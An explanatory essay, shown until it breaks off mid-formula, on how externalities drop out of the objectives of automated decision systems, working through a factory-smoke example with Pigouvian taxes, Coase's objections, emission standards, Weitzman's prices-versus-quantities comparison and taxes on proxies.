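# Externalities and unmeasured harms in the objectives of automated decision systems

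## What an externality is, and how it drops out of an objective

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who take no part in it. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) calls factory smoke the "standard example". Forty years earlier, the British economist Arthur Pigou had listed the losses smoke causes in a large town: injury to buildings and vegetables, extra washing of clothes and cleaning of rooms, and extra artificial light. The factory pays for its coal and workers but not for these losses, which Pigou called a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" (reprinted in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*).

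Suppose that the factory's owner hands the daily output decision to a computer program. Each ton of product sells for $100. The first ton costs about $20 to make, in fuel, wages and materials, and each further ton costs a dollar more than the one before. The owner wants as much profit as possible, so the program's objective function (the formula whose value an automated system tries to make as large, or as small, as possible) is

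profit(q) = 100q − (20q + q²/2),

where q is the number of tons made that day. The value peaks at 80 tons, where one more ton would cost as much to make as it sells for. The profit there is $3,200.

Suppose the smoke from each ton does $30 of harm in the town. That $30 is the marginal damage, the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. The private cost of a ton is what the owner pays to make it, and the social cost is the private cost plus the $30. At 80 tons the townspeople lose $2,400 a day, none of which appears in the formula. If the owner subtracts this harm, the objective becomes profit(q) − 30q, which peaks at 50 tons. The owner then earns $450 less a day, and the town loses $900 less. Some smoke remains because the first 50 tons are worth more than their social cost.

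Leaving the smoke out of the formula has the same effect as including it at a price of zero. The owner then produces too much, because the last ton before profit peaks earns almost nothing, and even a small harm from it can outweigh that gain. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the general result that firms overproduce goods that harm outsiders and underproduce goods that benefit them. In an example from *Thinking like an economist 11* (Pannell Discussions, 2005), a farmer who plants trees may lower the salinity of the neighbours' soil. That farmer will probably plant too few.

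None of this is unique to computers. Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists in general are interested in the private net product of their operations, not the social one. But an industrialist may also care about the harm to others out of conscience, or because he lives downwind of his own factory, while a program optimises only what its formula includes. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) lists neglect of people outside the decision as a common failing of optimisation in practice.

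### Direct harms and losses through prices

Other outsiders besides the town can lose. If many factories install the same program and the industry's output rises, the market price might fall from $100 to $95 a ton. An older factory that sells 40 tons a day would then take in $200 less each day, and its owner, like the town, would have had no say. Yet in the standard case economists count only the smoke as a market failure, meaning a source of inefficiency in what markets produce.

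The reason is that the customers of the older works keep the $200, while nobody gains the clean air that the town has lost. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, use the traditional names. Smoke is a technological externality because it directly affects other people's wellbeing or other firms' profits, and the lost revenue is a pecuniary externality because it acts only through prices. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, gives the notation for the direct kind. A person's utility is u(x, y), where x is the person's own choices and y is everyone else's. The townsperson chooses x but must take y, the smoke, as given, because there is no market in which to buy less of it.

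A fall in price also leads the older works to cut its output slightly and its customers to buy a little more. Greenwald and Stiglitz use the envelope theorem to explain why these adjustments hardly matter to total welfare when the price change is small. Each party was already at its own best choice, and a small move away from that choice makes little difference, just as a short step near the top of a hill barely changes your height. The argument holds only if firms and households take prices as given and do the best they can at those prices, supply equals demand, and prices reflect true costs.

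The opposite mistake is to treat a pecuniary loss as if it were a harm like smoke. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of shoes. When another buyer enters the market and raises the price, the other buyers pay more. If shoemakers receive that money as extra income, it is a transfer, not a social cost. Pigou at first counted it as a social cost that called for a tax, but a tax to prevent it would only imitate a monopsony, a dominant buyer who holds down purchases to hold down the price. A designer who wrote every outsider's loss into an objective function, without the matching gains, would therefore make the program's choices worse.

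The standard case may not describe real economies. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price effects have real consequences for welfare when information is imperfect or some markets do not exist, and they add that this covers "for practical purposes, all economies". In their example of a market where buyers know only the average quality of the goods on sale, anything that alters the mix of sellers changes what every buyer gets, much as smoke changes the air that every townsperson breathes.

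Even when gains and losses cancel in total, some people can end up worse off, and the analysis by Greenwald and Stiglitz assumes a government that can compensate them with lump-sum payments. In *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on the goals of AI systems, Korinek and Balwit (2022) count the wages that workers lose to automation as a pecuniary externality, but still think society may want to act on it because it cares about inequality. They are less concerned about a firm that loses customers to a competitor, since most societies permit competition as long as it is lawful and benefits consumers. The distinction between direct harm and harm through prices therefore answers a question about efficiency, under fairly strong assumptions, but doesn't determine whether the losses are fair.

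### Why a harm is missing

An objective can omit a harm because nobody foresaw it, nobody can measure it, nobody can trace it to a source, or the operator knows about it but does not pay for it. If the company also drains a marsh to extend its site, the example includes lost habitat as well as pollution.

Even a conscientious owner's formula will omit harms that the owner didn't foresee. The chimney may give off a compound that nobody has tested. Ten years after the diggers have left, it may turn out that the river's fish had spawned in the marsh. Foresight depends partly on effort, though, and Korinek and Balwit point out that operators may not have enough incentive to look for harms. They suggest impact assessments for AI systems, modeled on the environmental assessments that governments routinely require before someone builds a highway, an airport or an oil pipeline.

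Other harms, such as the loss of marsh birds, are foreseeable but have no price. An ecologist can count the birds, but a program that trades them against tons of product also needs a dollar value for each bird, and nobody buys or sells the birds of a marsh. Helbling classes biodiversity and clean air as public goods, meaning that no one can shut others out from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the next. They have no well-defined owners, and households and firms place too little value on them. Smoke causes some harms that have a price, such as extra laundry, and some that don't, such as a grey sky over the park.

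Attribution, tracing a harm to the party or decision that caused it, can fail even when the harm has an agreed price. If ten factories operate in the valley and the only soot monitor is in the town square, it measures just the total, and each owner can blame the other nine. Habitat often disappears in the same way, when a hundred landowners each clear a small patch and no single patch determines whether the species survives. Helbling notes that uncertainty about who is responsible for damage lets decision-makers profit while others bear the cost. In *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 10*, a commentary on a widely used textbook, Hill discusses "meta-externalities", harms that come from the economic system as a whole, and quotes the remark that "no single corporation has major responsibilities" for them. Hill's largest example is climate disruption. Attribution is perhaps less of a problem there than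 it sounds, because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so a regulator can meter emissions without tracing a particular flood to a particular chimney.

The remaining case is a harm that the operator understands and ignores. The owner has read the town's health survey, and the company's own consultant has counted the nests in the marsh, but the owner keeps the formula because a better one would cost $450 a day. Berta argues that a harm the polluter knows about still fits the well-known definition by the economists Baumol and Oates, on which an externality is something that others choose "without particular attention" to its effects on the victim. A firm picks a dirty technology because it is cheap, knows that it is dirty, and gives the dirt no weight either way. Malice is different, and the economist E. J. Mishan, whom Berta quotes, refused to call it an externality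 when someone deliberately pours acid into a distillery's stream.

More research can help with a harm that is unforeseen, unmeasured or untraced, but not with one that the system's owner knows about and doesn't pay for, because the owner lacks a reason to care. In practice these causes overlap, since an owner who will never have to pay for a harm has little reason to commission the study that would reveal it.

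### Two gaps

A machine's formula can omit a harm either because the operator's goals differ from society's or because the formula differs from what the operator wants.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. Their example is an invented developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise the time people spend on a social network. The model increases political polarisation. They give two versions of the story, with the same software and the same harm but a different attitude from Mark. In the first, he is dismayed because he never thought about politics when he chose the goal, and the failure is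 one of direct alignment. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, so the model is doing what its operator wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

The same is true of the factory. If the owner cares nothing for the town, a program that chooses 80 tons is in perfect direct alignment with the owner, and the conflict is between the owner and society. A Pigouvian tax, a charge per ton equal to the marginal damage, addresses that conflict. At $30 a ton, the tax makes the smoke one of the owner's costs, and the most profitable output becomes 50 tons. If the owner hates the smoke but forgot to include it in the program's objective, there is no conflict with society, and the owner needs a better objective function.

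The tax affects the program only through the operator. If the owner had told the program to maximise tonnage, the monthly tax bill would not change output until somebody rewrote the formula. Engineers can add a smoke term to the formula, but an untaxed owner gives up $450 a day by keeping it. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, doubt that companies running optimising systems can be relied on to reduce what the paper calls "optimization externalities", since they may lack the incentives or the means.

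*POTs* (2018), a paper on ways for people to defend themselves against optimising systems, distinguishes the value a provider extracts from a machine (the provider's utility) from the machine's value to people and the environment (its social utility). It defines social utility twice, once with a "god's view" of everything the machine affects and once from the perspective of the machine's specification. A machine can satisfy its specification completely and still do harm that only the first definition counts. The paper's example is a navigation app such as Waze, whose heavy use can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who have never installed it.

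Society can also impose norms on the machine directly. Korinek and Balwit observe that until recently it imposed them only on operators, who were left to pass them on to their machines. That is enough if the operator complies and the machine does what the operator intends. If either condition fails, they favour rules that bind the AI system itself. A requirement that lending software be unbiased limits what an unscrupulous bank can do with it, and an inspector can test an algorithm for bias more easily than a few hundred loan officers. The equivalent for the factory would be a rule that any program that sets output must include a term for smoke.

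All of this assumes that society has a goal to pass on. The figure of 50 tons came from adding the owner's dollars to the town's dollars with equal weight, regardless of who is rich or poor. That is one of many possible social welfare functions (formulas that score outcomes for a whole society). Korinek and Balwit concede that no general method turns the preferences of many people into a complete and consistent ranking, so they settle for a partial ranking based on the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Most people would accept that 50 tons is better than 80 if the figures are right. But they may never agree on whether 50 is better than 45 when the people who breathe the smoke are poorer than the people who own the factory.

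The figures may be wrong, and that affects both remedies, because the tax authority needs the $30 figure to set the tax and the engineer needs it to write the formula.

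## Theory: a tax equal to the harm, and what it must know

Pigou's case for a tax starts from a country's total income, which he called the national dividend. If one more unit of labour and capital adds more value in farming than in brewing, moving a unit from brewing to farming raises the total. No further gain is possible once the last unit adds the same value everywhere. Pigou called this added value the marginal social net product, and it includes benefits and harms to outsiders. Owners pursue the private net product, which counts only their own gain, so self-interest directs resources to where they add the most value only if the private and social products match.

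A contract can narrow some of these gaps. A tenant farmer near the end of a lease tends to exhaust the soil, and a better lease can make him pay for that. But Pigou saw that no contract helps when the loss falls on somebody who never signed it. The state can then use "bounties and taxes". His examples include the special taxes that most countries put on alcohol, which adds to the cost of police and prisons, and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that cars wore out. He also liked the economist Alfred Marshall's proposal that anyone who built a house in a crowded district should contribute to free playgrounds.

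Pigou gave no formula for these charges. Coase found him "lacking in detail" on taxes and credited later economists with the precise version, in which the tax equals the damage. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observe that this version has rarely proved feasible.

### Deriving the rate

Let B(q) be a factory's private benefit from making q tons a year, meaning its revenue less its own costs, and let D(q) be the harm its smoke does to others. Write B′ and D′ for the benefit and the harm of one more ton. Suppose that each further ton is worth less to the owner than the last and does at least as much harm. An untaxed owner expands until one more ton is worth nothing to him, so B′(q) = 0. Welfare, B(q) − D(q), peaks at the output q* where B′(q*) = D′(q*). Under a tax of t per ton the owner keeps B(q) − tq and stops where B′(q) =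 t. He therefore stops at q* if

t = D′(q*),

which is the marginal damage at the socially best output. The tax payment doesn't appear in welfare because the treasury gains what the owner loses.

Suppose instead that the owner's benefit is B(q) = 120q − q² and the neighbours' harm is D(q) = q²/2, in dollars, where q is output in tons. One more ton is worth 120 − 2q dollars to the owner and does q dollars of harm. Each ton therefore does more harm than the one before, whereas every ton from the earlier factory did $30 of harm. Without a tax, the owner makes 60 tons and earns $3,600, the neighbours lose $1,800, and welfare is $1,800. The best output is 40 tons, where 120 − 2q equals q. Private benefit is then $3,200, harm is $800, and welfare is $2,400. Marginal damage at 40 tons is $40, so a tax of $40 per ton leads the owner to choose that output.

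The owner's income after tax falls from $3,600 to $1,600. The neighbours gain $1,000 and the treasury collects $1,600, so the country is $600 better off overall. The tax bill is twice the harm that remains, because the owner pays $40 on every ton although only the fortieth does about $40 of harm.

A regulator who measures the harm of one more ton at today's output of 60 tons will get $60, which is the true marginal damage but at the wrong output. A $60 tax cuts production to 30 tons, and welfare is $2,250. Another regulator sets the tax at $20, half the right rate, perhaps by confusing average damage with marginal damage. At 40 tons the total harm is $800, an average of $20 a ton. The $20 tax leaves output at 50 tons, and welfare is again $2,250.

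| Tax per ton | Output (tons) | Private benefit | Harm | Welfare | Loss against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $600 |
| $20 | 50 | $3,500 | $1,250 | $2,250 | $150 |
| $40 | 40 | $3,200 | $800 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $60 | 30 | $2,700 | $450 | $2,250 | $150 |
| $80 | 20 | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 | $600 |
| $100 | 10 | $1,100 | $50 | $1,050 | $1,350 |

The losses follow a simple rule. Welfare in this example is 120q − 1.5q², which is the same as 2,400 − 1.5(q − 40)². Each extra dollar of tax lowers output by half a ton, so an error of (t − 40) in the tax moves output by half that amount, and

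loss = ⅜ (t − 40)².

An error of $10 costs $37.50, an error of $20 costs $150, and an error of $40 costs $600. Small errors cost little because the tons just above or below 40 are worth about as much to the owner as they cost the neighbours. Larger errors also add or remove tons further from 40, where the gap between the two amounts grows.

### Correcting the rate, or replacing it with a schedule

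The regulator who started at $60 could measure the marginal damage again. At 30 tons it is $30, so the next tax is $30 and output rises to 45 tons. The following rates are $45, $37.50 and $41.25, and the error halves each time. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that a state that collects the tax sees how much the firm emits at each rate, so it can infer something about the firm's costs and adjust the tax. They warn that a firm that foresees this will choose its emissions partly to influence the next rate.

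Trial and error works here because marginal damage rises half as steeply as marginal benefit falls. If damage rose more steeply than benefit fell, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. The regulator also has to see the harm soon after each change in the tax, which is possible with dirty laundry but not with a disease that takes twenty years to appear. The economist William Baumol, whom Coase quotes, defended the logic of Pigou's tax but conceded that nobody knew how to approximate the right rates by trial and error.

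Kaplow and Shavell propose a tax that requires less information. Instead of a flat rate, the state charges the firm the whole schedule of harm, which here means a yearly bill of q²/2. The owner then maximises 120q − q² − q²/2, which is the formula for welfare, so he chooses 40 tons. The regulator never has to learn what a ton is worth to him. With a flat rate the regulator does have to learn this, because $40 is the right rate only if the best output is 40 tons. If demand rises and the private benefit becomes 150q − q², the best output is 50 tons, and the owner chooses it under the schedule without any change in the law. Under a flat tax of $40 he chooses 55 tons, at a welfare loss of $37.50.

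Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to harm that is itself uncertain. If scientists think the smoke is equally likely to be harmless or to do q² of damage, the state should charge the average of the two, which is again q²/2. The charge will turn out to be too high or too low, but no other rule does better on the information available beforehand. The proof assumes that the factors that determine the harm are unrelated to those that determine the firm's costs. Kaplow and Shavell think this is usually reasonable, since a pollutant's effect on the human body has little to do with the price of filters.

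The schedule is less simple with many firms. If the harm depends on the total smoke over a city, each firm's marginal damage depends on what all the others emit, which no firm knows when it decides how much to emit. Kaplow and Shavell suggest adding up the reports at the end of a period, say a week, and setting the rate from the total, so firms would have to guess the rate until then.

### What the regulator has to measure

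Both versions of the tax rest on the harm formula. To write one for a real chimney, and to send the bill to the right address, a regulator needs to know:

- The quantity emitted. If the meter misses half the smoke, a rate of $40 on recorded tons works like a rate of $20 on actual tons, and output settles at 50.
- Who emitted it. Pigou admired a provision in Britain's National Insurance Act that charged the cost of unusual sickness in a district to an employer, a local authority or a water company. It applied only if someone could show that the sickness came from that body's neglect.
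- Where and when. Smoke over a town harms more people than smoke over a moor. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an atmospheric inversion, a weather condition that can make emissions unusually harmful on a particular day.
- The path from emission to harm, meaning how far the smoke travels, how much of it people breathe and what that dose does to them. Coase adds that the damage to one property can depend on the damage to others.
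- The value of the harm in money. Pigou deliberately passed over the question of which harms fit "the measuring rod of money", on the ground that it was a formality. A regulator who has to publish a rate can't pass over it, and economists have developed surveys and damage models for the purpose.
- How marginal damage changes with output. In the example it is $60 at today's output and $40 at the best one.

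Errors in these items multiply. A regulator who underestimates both the dose and the value of each illness by a fifth will set a rate of $25.60 instead of the correct $40. The resulting loss of about $78 is tolerable, but more errors, or larger ones, could increase it. A regulator who cannot measure the smoke may have to tax a proxy such as coal, or set a cap.

### Coase's objection

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase argued that economists had misdescribed the problem before proposing a tax, because harm is reciprocal. The smoke hurts the neighbours, but stopping it hurts the factory, so the question is which of the two should be allowed to harm the other. He found a hint of this in Pigou, who lists smoke prevention among services that nobody pays for. That suggests paying the factory a bounty, where a modern economist would suggest a tax. In the example, the two have the same effect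 on output. If the state pays the owner $40 for each ton he produces below 60, he forgoes $40 with each ton he makes, and he again stops at 40 tons.

In Coase's best-known case, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's fields. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he pays that $3 when he adds the third steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that payment by keeping the third. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so bargaining leads to the same herd size, and the liability rule changes only who is richer.

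The same reasoning would apply to the smoke if it harmed only one laundry. Suppose the laundry has a right to clean air. The owner can buy permission to make 40 tons for anything between $800, which covers the harm, and $3,200, which is all he earns from them. If instead the owner has a right to emit, the laundry can pay him to cut back from 60 tons to 40. The cut costs him $400 and saves the laundry $1,000, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Either way, output ends at 40 tons, and no official has to measure anything, because the laundry knows its own losses and the owner knows his own profits.

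Two conditions have to hold. The law must settle who has the right, because nobody can buy or sell permission until it is clear who can give it. Bargaining must also take little money and effort. Coase says it involves finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. The economist Paul Samuelson doubted that bargaining would always succeed even if it took no money or effort, since two parties can quarrel over how to share the gain and end up with none. Coase granted that this could happen but thought it rare, pointing out that people buy and sell houses every day with the same kind of gain to divide.

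If the harm is spread over 1,000 households instead of one laundry, a cut from 60 tons to 40 is worth $1 a year to each household. The owner wants at least $400, or 40 cents from each, which leaves 60 cents per household to cover finding one another, agreeing on an offer and watching the chimney. The time spent at a single evening meeting is worth more than that. Besides, a household that refuses to contribute still breathes the cleaner air, so each does best by letting the others pay.

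Giving the households the right to clean air doesn't solve this. The owner would then need 1,000 signatures, and the last household to sign could hold out for a large part of his profit.

Coase recognized this. He wrote that smoke may affect "a vast number of people engaged in a wide variety of activities", and he named direct government regulation as one alternative when bargaining costs too much. Costless bargains occupy only a small part of *The Problem of Social Cost*, despite its reputation as a celebration of private bargaining. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* counts seven and a half of its forty-four pages in the first four sections, which contain those bargains. Coase later wrote that a world without bargaining costs was the one he had hoped to persuade economists to leave. Read this way, his argument gives a good reason to doubt that a tax is needed between two neighbours,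 but a much weaker reason to doubt that one is needed where a factory has a whole town downwind.

### When the victims can avoid the harm more cheaply

Coase's second objection, which still applies when there are many victims, is that even a perfectly measured tax can leave society worse off than no tax. Suppose that a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, that a device to prevent it costs $90 a year, and that the people affected could move or protect themselves for $40 a year. A tax equal to the $100 of damage makes the owner install the device, so society spends $50 more than it would have without the tax.

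Baumol replied that a properly calculated tax avoids this mistake. The relevant harm is what remains after the victims have made their cheapest adjustment, plus the cost of that adjustment, which here comes to $40. The owner pays the $40 and goes on emitting, and the residents move. Coase accepted the logic but called such tax proposals "the stuff that dreams are made of" because of the information they require. The regulator would have to ask everyone near the factory, and everyone who might move there if the air were cleaner, what damage they would suffer under each pattern of emissions, many years ahead, what they could do about it and at what cost. Coase said that most people wouldn't know, and that those who did would have no interest in telling.

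The people harmed must also have a reason to make the adjustment, and who receives the money affects whether they do. Economists usually present Pigou's tax as one paid to the treasury. Coase uses the example of a railway whose sparks burn crops to show what can happen when the victims receive the money instead. Running one train year-round brings in $150, costs $50 and burns $60 of crops, so the railway could compensate the farmers and still make money. But farmers who know that the railway will pay the market price for burnt crops have no reason to leave the land beside the track unplanted. If they plant it and the damage doubles to $120, even one train runs at a loss and the line closes. If the tax goes to the treasury, the farmers bear their own losses, so they will keep their crops away from the sparks where that is cheaper than losing them.

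### Knowledge that no regulator holds

Coase's complaint about the survey is a special case of an older argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single person ever has all the facts needed to run an economy. The facts are scattered in incomplete fragments, and many of the important ones are local, such as which machine is idle this week or which field floods. By this argument, no regulator of the smoke can know what a ton of product is worth to each owner, how each household suffers, or which families were about to leave the district anyway.

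Pigou's chapter gives such critics some support, as Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) remarks. It includes a story about Irish farm rents, which courts revised periodically. In practice the courts relied heavily on what a farm was producing in the fifteenth year, so a tenant could gain by letting the land run down. When two brothers divided a farm into equal shares, the good farmer won a rent cut of 7½ per cent and the bad one a cut of 17½ per cent. The courts lacked a fact that only the tenants had, and by relying instead on output, which they could see, they rewarded the worse farmer. A pollution regulator who depends on what firms and residents report could have the same problem.

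The objection applies more to knowledge of harm than to knowledge of costs, however. A planner who sets every factory's output has to know every factory's costs, but a regulator who charges by the schedule of harm doesn't, because each owner compares the charge with costs that only he knows. Kaplow and Shavell regard this use of the firm's private knowledge as the main advantage of such a tax. The regulator still has to know the harm, but some of that knowledge is scientific. *Hayek, Knowledge, and Carbon Taxes* (Dolan 2017) starts from Hayek's distinction between scientific knowledge and knowledge of particular times and places, and concludes that Hayek might have supported a carbon tax. That seems right for a gas whose effect doesn't depend on which chimney released it. But the harm from smoke over one valley depends on who lives there and what they could do to avoid it, so Hayek's objection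 still largely applies.

The need for knowledge also applies to leaving the harm untaxed. *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets* argues that when there are external costs, Hayek cannot know that an unregulated market does better than a regulated one, because the comparison requires knowledge of welfare that he says nobody has. Leaving the smoke untaxed amounts to charging $0 a ton, and a regulator who doubts every estimate of the harm has no special reason to trust an estimate of zero. Coase expressed no opinion on whether a defective tax might be better than inaction.

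In the example, the right tax is $40, and any tax between $0 and $80 leaves welfare above the untaxed $1,800. A tax that is 50% too low or too high still achieves $450 of the possible $600 gain. When marginal benefit and marginal damage are straight lines, as they are here, any tax less than twice the right one is better than no tax. A regulator who only wants to be sure of an improvement can therefore charge for just the well-established part of the harm, though this leaves too much smoke.

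The improvement also has to exceed the cost of the meters and inspectors. If they cost $500 a year, a tax that improves welfare by $450 is a net loss. An estimate of the harm can also be more than twice the true figure. With a tax of $100 a ton, welfare in the example drops to $1,050, far below its level with no tax. A tax can be worse than none even when the regulator measures the damage accurately, if the victims can avoid it cheaply. In Coase's case of the $40 move, the right charge is $40 a year, and any charge above the $90 cost of the device is worse than none.

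## Theory: remedies when the harm is poorly measured

A regulator may be able to measure smoke without being able to put a dollar figure on the harm it does. Baumol and Oates proposed a remedy that needs only the measurement. The regulator picks a physical standard, such as a ceiling on the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, or a level of oxygen that a river must exceed 99% of the time. It then charges every polluter the same rate per unit of waste and raises the rate until the readings meet the standard.

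Suppose two factories each emit 40 tons of smoke a year and the town wants to halve the total. Factory A can remove its first ton for about $1, and each further ton costs a dollar more. Factory B pays three times as much for each ton. If the town orders both to cut 20 tons, A spends $200 and B spends $600. If the town instead charges $30 per ton emitted, A cuts 30 tons, because the thirtieth costs $30 to remove, and B cuts 10. The same reduction now costs $600 instead of $800. The town could find the right rate without seeing either factory's accounts. At $15, the two would cut only 20 tons between them, and the town would know from its monitors that the rate was too low.

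The charge gives the cheapest reduction because each factory cuts pollution until cutting one more ton would cost as much as the charge per ton, so shifting cuts from one factory to the other could not save money. Baumol and Oates prove that this holds for monopolists as well as competitors, and for firms that pursue growth or sales instead of profit, as long as they minimise the cost of what they make and cannot influence the prices of their inputs. In one case they cite, a uniform charge would have met a water standard at about half the cost of direct controls.

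The proof also assumes that firms take the charge as given, but Kaplow and Shavell's warning that firms may try to influence the next rate applies here too. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) ran laboratory experiments on a charge that adjusts by a simple rule until pollution meets a standard, so firms could cut pollution more now to pay less later. They varied the starting rate, the speed of adjustment and the type of tax, and found that in equilibrium pollution met the standard on average in every setting.

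### The price inside a cap

The authority can also meet a standard by issuing a fixed number of permits that firms may trade. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, credits tradable permits to John Dales and the uniform charge to Allen Kneese and Blair Bower. Permits and charges are more alike than they seem, because any cap that restricts a firm creates a price.

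Take the factory whose owner gains 120q − q² from q tons of output while the neighbours lose q²/2. If the law limits him to k tons, his problem is to make

120q − q² + λ(k − q)

as large as possible, where λ is the shadow price, the gain in the objective from loosening the limit by one unit. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero at q = k gives λ = 120 − 2k. With a cap of 40 tons the shadow price is $40, the same as the ideal tax. With a cap of 60 tons or more the limit doesn't bind, and the shadow price is zero. If a computer program sets the output, it will choose 40 tons whether the owner gives it a limit of 40 or adds a cost of $40 per ton to its objective. The difference is in who gets the money, since under the tax the owner also pays the treasury $1,600.

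| Cap (tons) | Shadow price | Harm of the last ton |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 | $20 |
| 30 | $60 | $30 |
| 40 | $40 | $40 |
| 50 | $20 | $50 |
| 60 | $0 | $60 |

A committee that sets the standard at 50 tons because the number sounds moderate has in effect decided that preventing one more ton isn't worth $20, although that ton does $50 of harm. It has put a value on the damage without having to state or defend one. The standard also contains a judgement about location, because Baumol and Oates apply their limit to total emissions, which treats a ton emitted beside a school the same as a ton emitted beside a quarry.

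Baumol and Oates call their standards "somewhat arbitrary" and want governments to use them sparingly, because a regulator who knows too little to set a tax can't be sure what a standard will do either. They would impose one only where pollution clearly does serious harm, for instance to health, and where firms can reduce it without huge expense. In such cases, reducing pollution raises welfare over most of the range of pollution levels, so even a badly chosen standard is likely to help. They regard refusing to act in these cases without knowing the exact optimum as "a kind of perverse perfectionism".

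They also suggest revising the standard once its cost is known. If a charge of $20 holds output at 50 tons, the committee can ask whether the last ton does more than $20 of harm, which is easier to answer than how much harm it does. If it does, the committee tightens the standard, and by repeating the process it can approach the Pigouvian result.

### A tax or a cap when costs are uncertain

With full information, a tax of $40 and a cap of 40 tons lead to the same output. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator must set one before learning the firm's costs.

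Suppose changes in demand or fuel prices raise or lower the owner's marginal benefit by $20 with equal probability. One more ton is then worth 140 − 2q dollars to him in a good year and 100 − 2q in a bad one. He knows which kind of year it is, but the regulator doesn't. He makes 40 tons in either year under the cap, but under the tax he makes 50 in a good year and 30 in a bad one.

| | Best output (tons) | Welfare under the tax | Welfare under the cap |
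|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 46.7 | $3,250 | $3,200 |
| Bad year | 33.3 | $1,650 | $1,600 |

The owner reacts too strongly under the tax and not at all under the cap, but the tax brings him closer to the best output and yields $50 more welfare either way. Charging him according to the whole schedule of harm, q²/2, would do better than both, with average welfare of about $2,467 against $2,450 for the tax. Weitzman leaves such schedules aside because he assumes that complicated instructions cost too much to draw up and follow.

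For the general case, let b be the amount by which marginal private benefit falls with each ton, d the amount by which marginal damage rises, and σ² the variance of the shift in marginal private benefit. Weitzman states his formula for a good such as clean air. For a polluting output, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

Δ = σ²/(2b) − dσ²/(2b²) = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

A shift of θ dollars changes output under the tax by θ/b tons. The term σ²/(2b) is the owner's average gain from being able to adjust output. The term dσ²/(2b²) is the extra harm from the swings in output, because ten extra tons add more harm than ten fewer tons prevent. In the example, b is 2, d is 1 and σ² is 400, so the gain is $100 and the extra harm is $50.

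If marginal damage instead rises by $4 per ton but still equals $40 at 40 tons, it is $80 at 50 tons and zero at 30. The swings in output then cost $200 instead of $50, and the cap is better by $100. A cap therefore suits harms that increase sharply near some threshold, such as Weitzman's example of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A tax suits harms that grow steadily, because each ton does roughly the same damage whatever the total.

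A tax can also perform badly when marginal benefit is nearly flat, because a small surprise then changes output a lot. If b were 0.5 in the original example, the owner would make 80 tons in a good year and none in a bad one, and the tax would do $400 worse than the cap. Weitzman suspected that planners who know little about either slope would often prefer to set quantities for this reason. Having many firms strengthens the case for a tax if their costs vary independently, because the firms that can cut cheaply then do more of the cutting.

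Uncertainty about the damage doesn't favour either a tax or a cap if the uncertainty is unrelated to costs. Suppose the regulator knows the owner's benefit exactly, but marginal damage could turn out $20 higher or lower than expected. The owner bears none of the damage, so he makes 40 tons under either policy, and the neighbours suffer the same harm. Better knowledge of the damage would help the regulator set either the tax or the cap.

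The cap can become the better choice if damage and private benefit rise together. On hot, still days people may want more electricity just when smoke lingers over the town. If marginal damage and marginal private benefit are both $20 higher in good years and both $20 lower in bad ones, then under the tax the owner emits most when each ton does the most harm. This adds an average loss of $200 under the tax, which goes from $50 better than the cap to $150 worse.

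Weitzman's comparison matters only while the regulator cannot change the price or quantity it has set. In *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2019), Weitzman examined permits that firms can save for later years or borrow from future ones. He used a simple model in which firms learn about future costs two periods before regulators do. In any given circumstance, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity gave higher expected welfare than these flexible permits.

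### Taxing a proxy

When a tax falls on a proxy for a harm, such as coal, its effectiveness depends on how closely the proxy tracks the harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which a standard regression statistic measures that effectiveness.

Suppose shops sell four models of coal stove, which burn 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms of coal an hour. Over its lifetime, a single stove does $10, $40, $20 or $50 of harm, respectively. The third model burns more than the second but does less harm because people mostly use it in weekend cottages. An ideal tax on each stove would equal the harm it does, but the law allows only a uniform tax or one based on coal use.

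| Coal per hour (kg) | Harm | Uniform tax | Error | Tax on coal use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $30 | +$20 | $15 | +$5 |
| 2 | $40 | $30 | −$10 | $25 | −$15 |
| 3 | $20 | $30 | +$10 | $35 | +$15 |
| 4 | $50 | $30 | −$20 | $45 | −$5 |

The tax on coal use is $5 plus $10 per kilogram. This is the straight line that ordinary least squares regression fits to the harms, the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. That sum is 500, compared with 1,000 for the uniform tax, so coal use accounts for half of the variation in harm (R² = 0.5).

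To turn these errors into dollars, Jacobsen and colleagues start from a general formula for the welfare lost through wrong taxes,

loss = −½ Σⱼ Σₖ eⱼ eₖ (∂xⱼ/∂tₖ),

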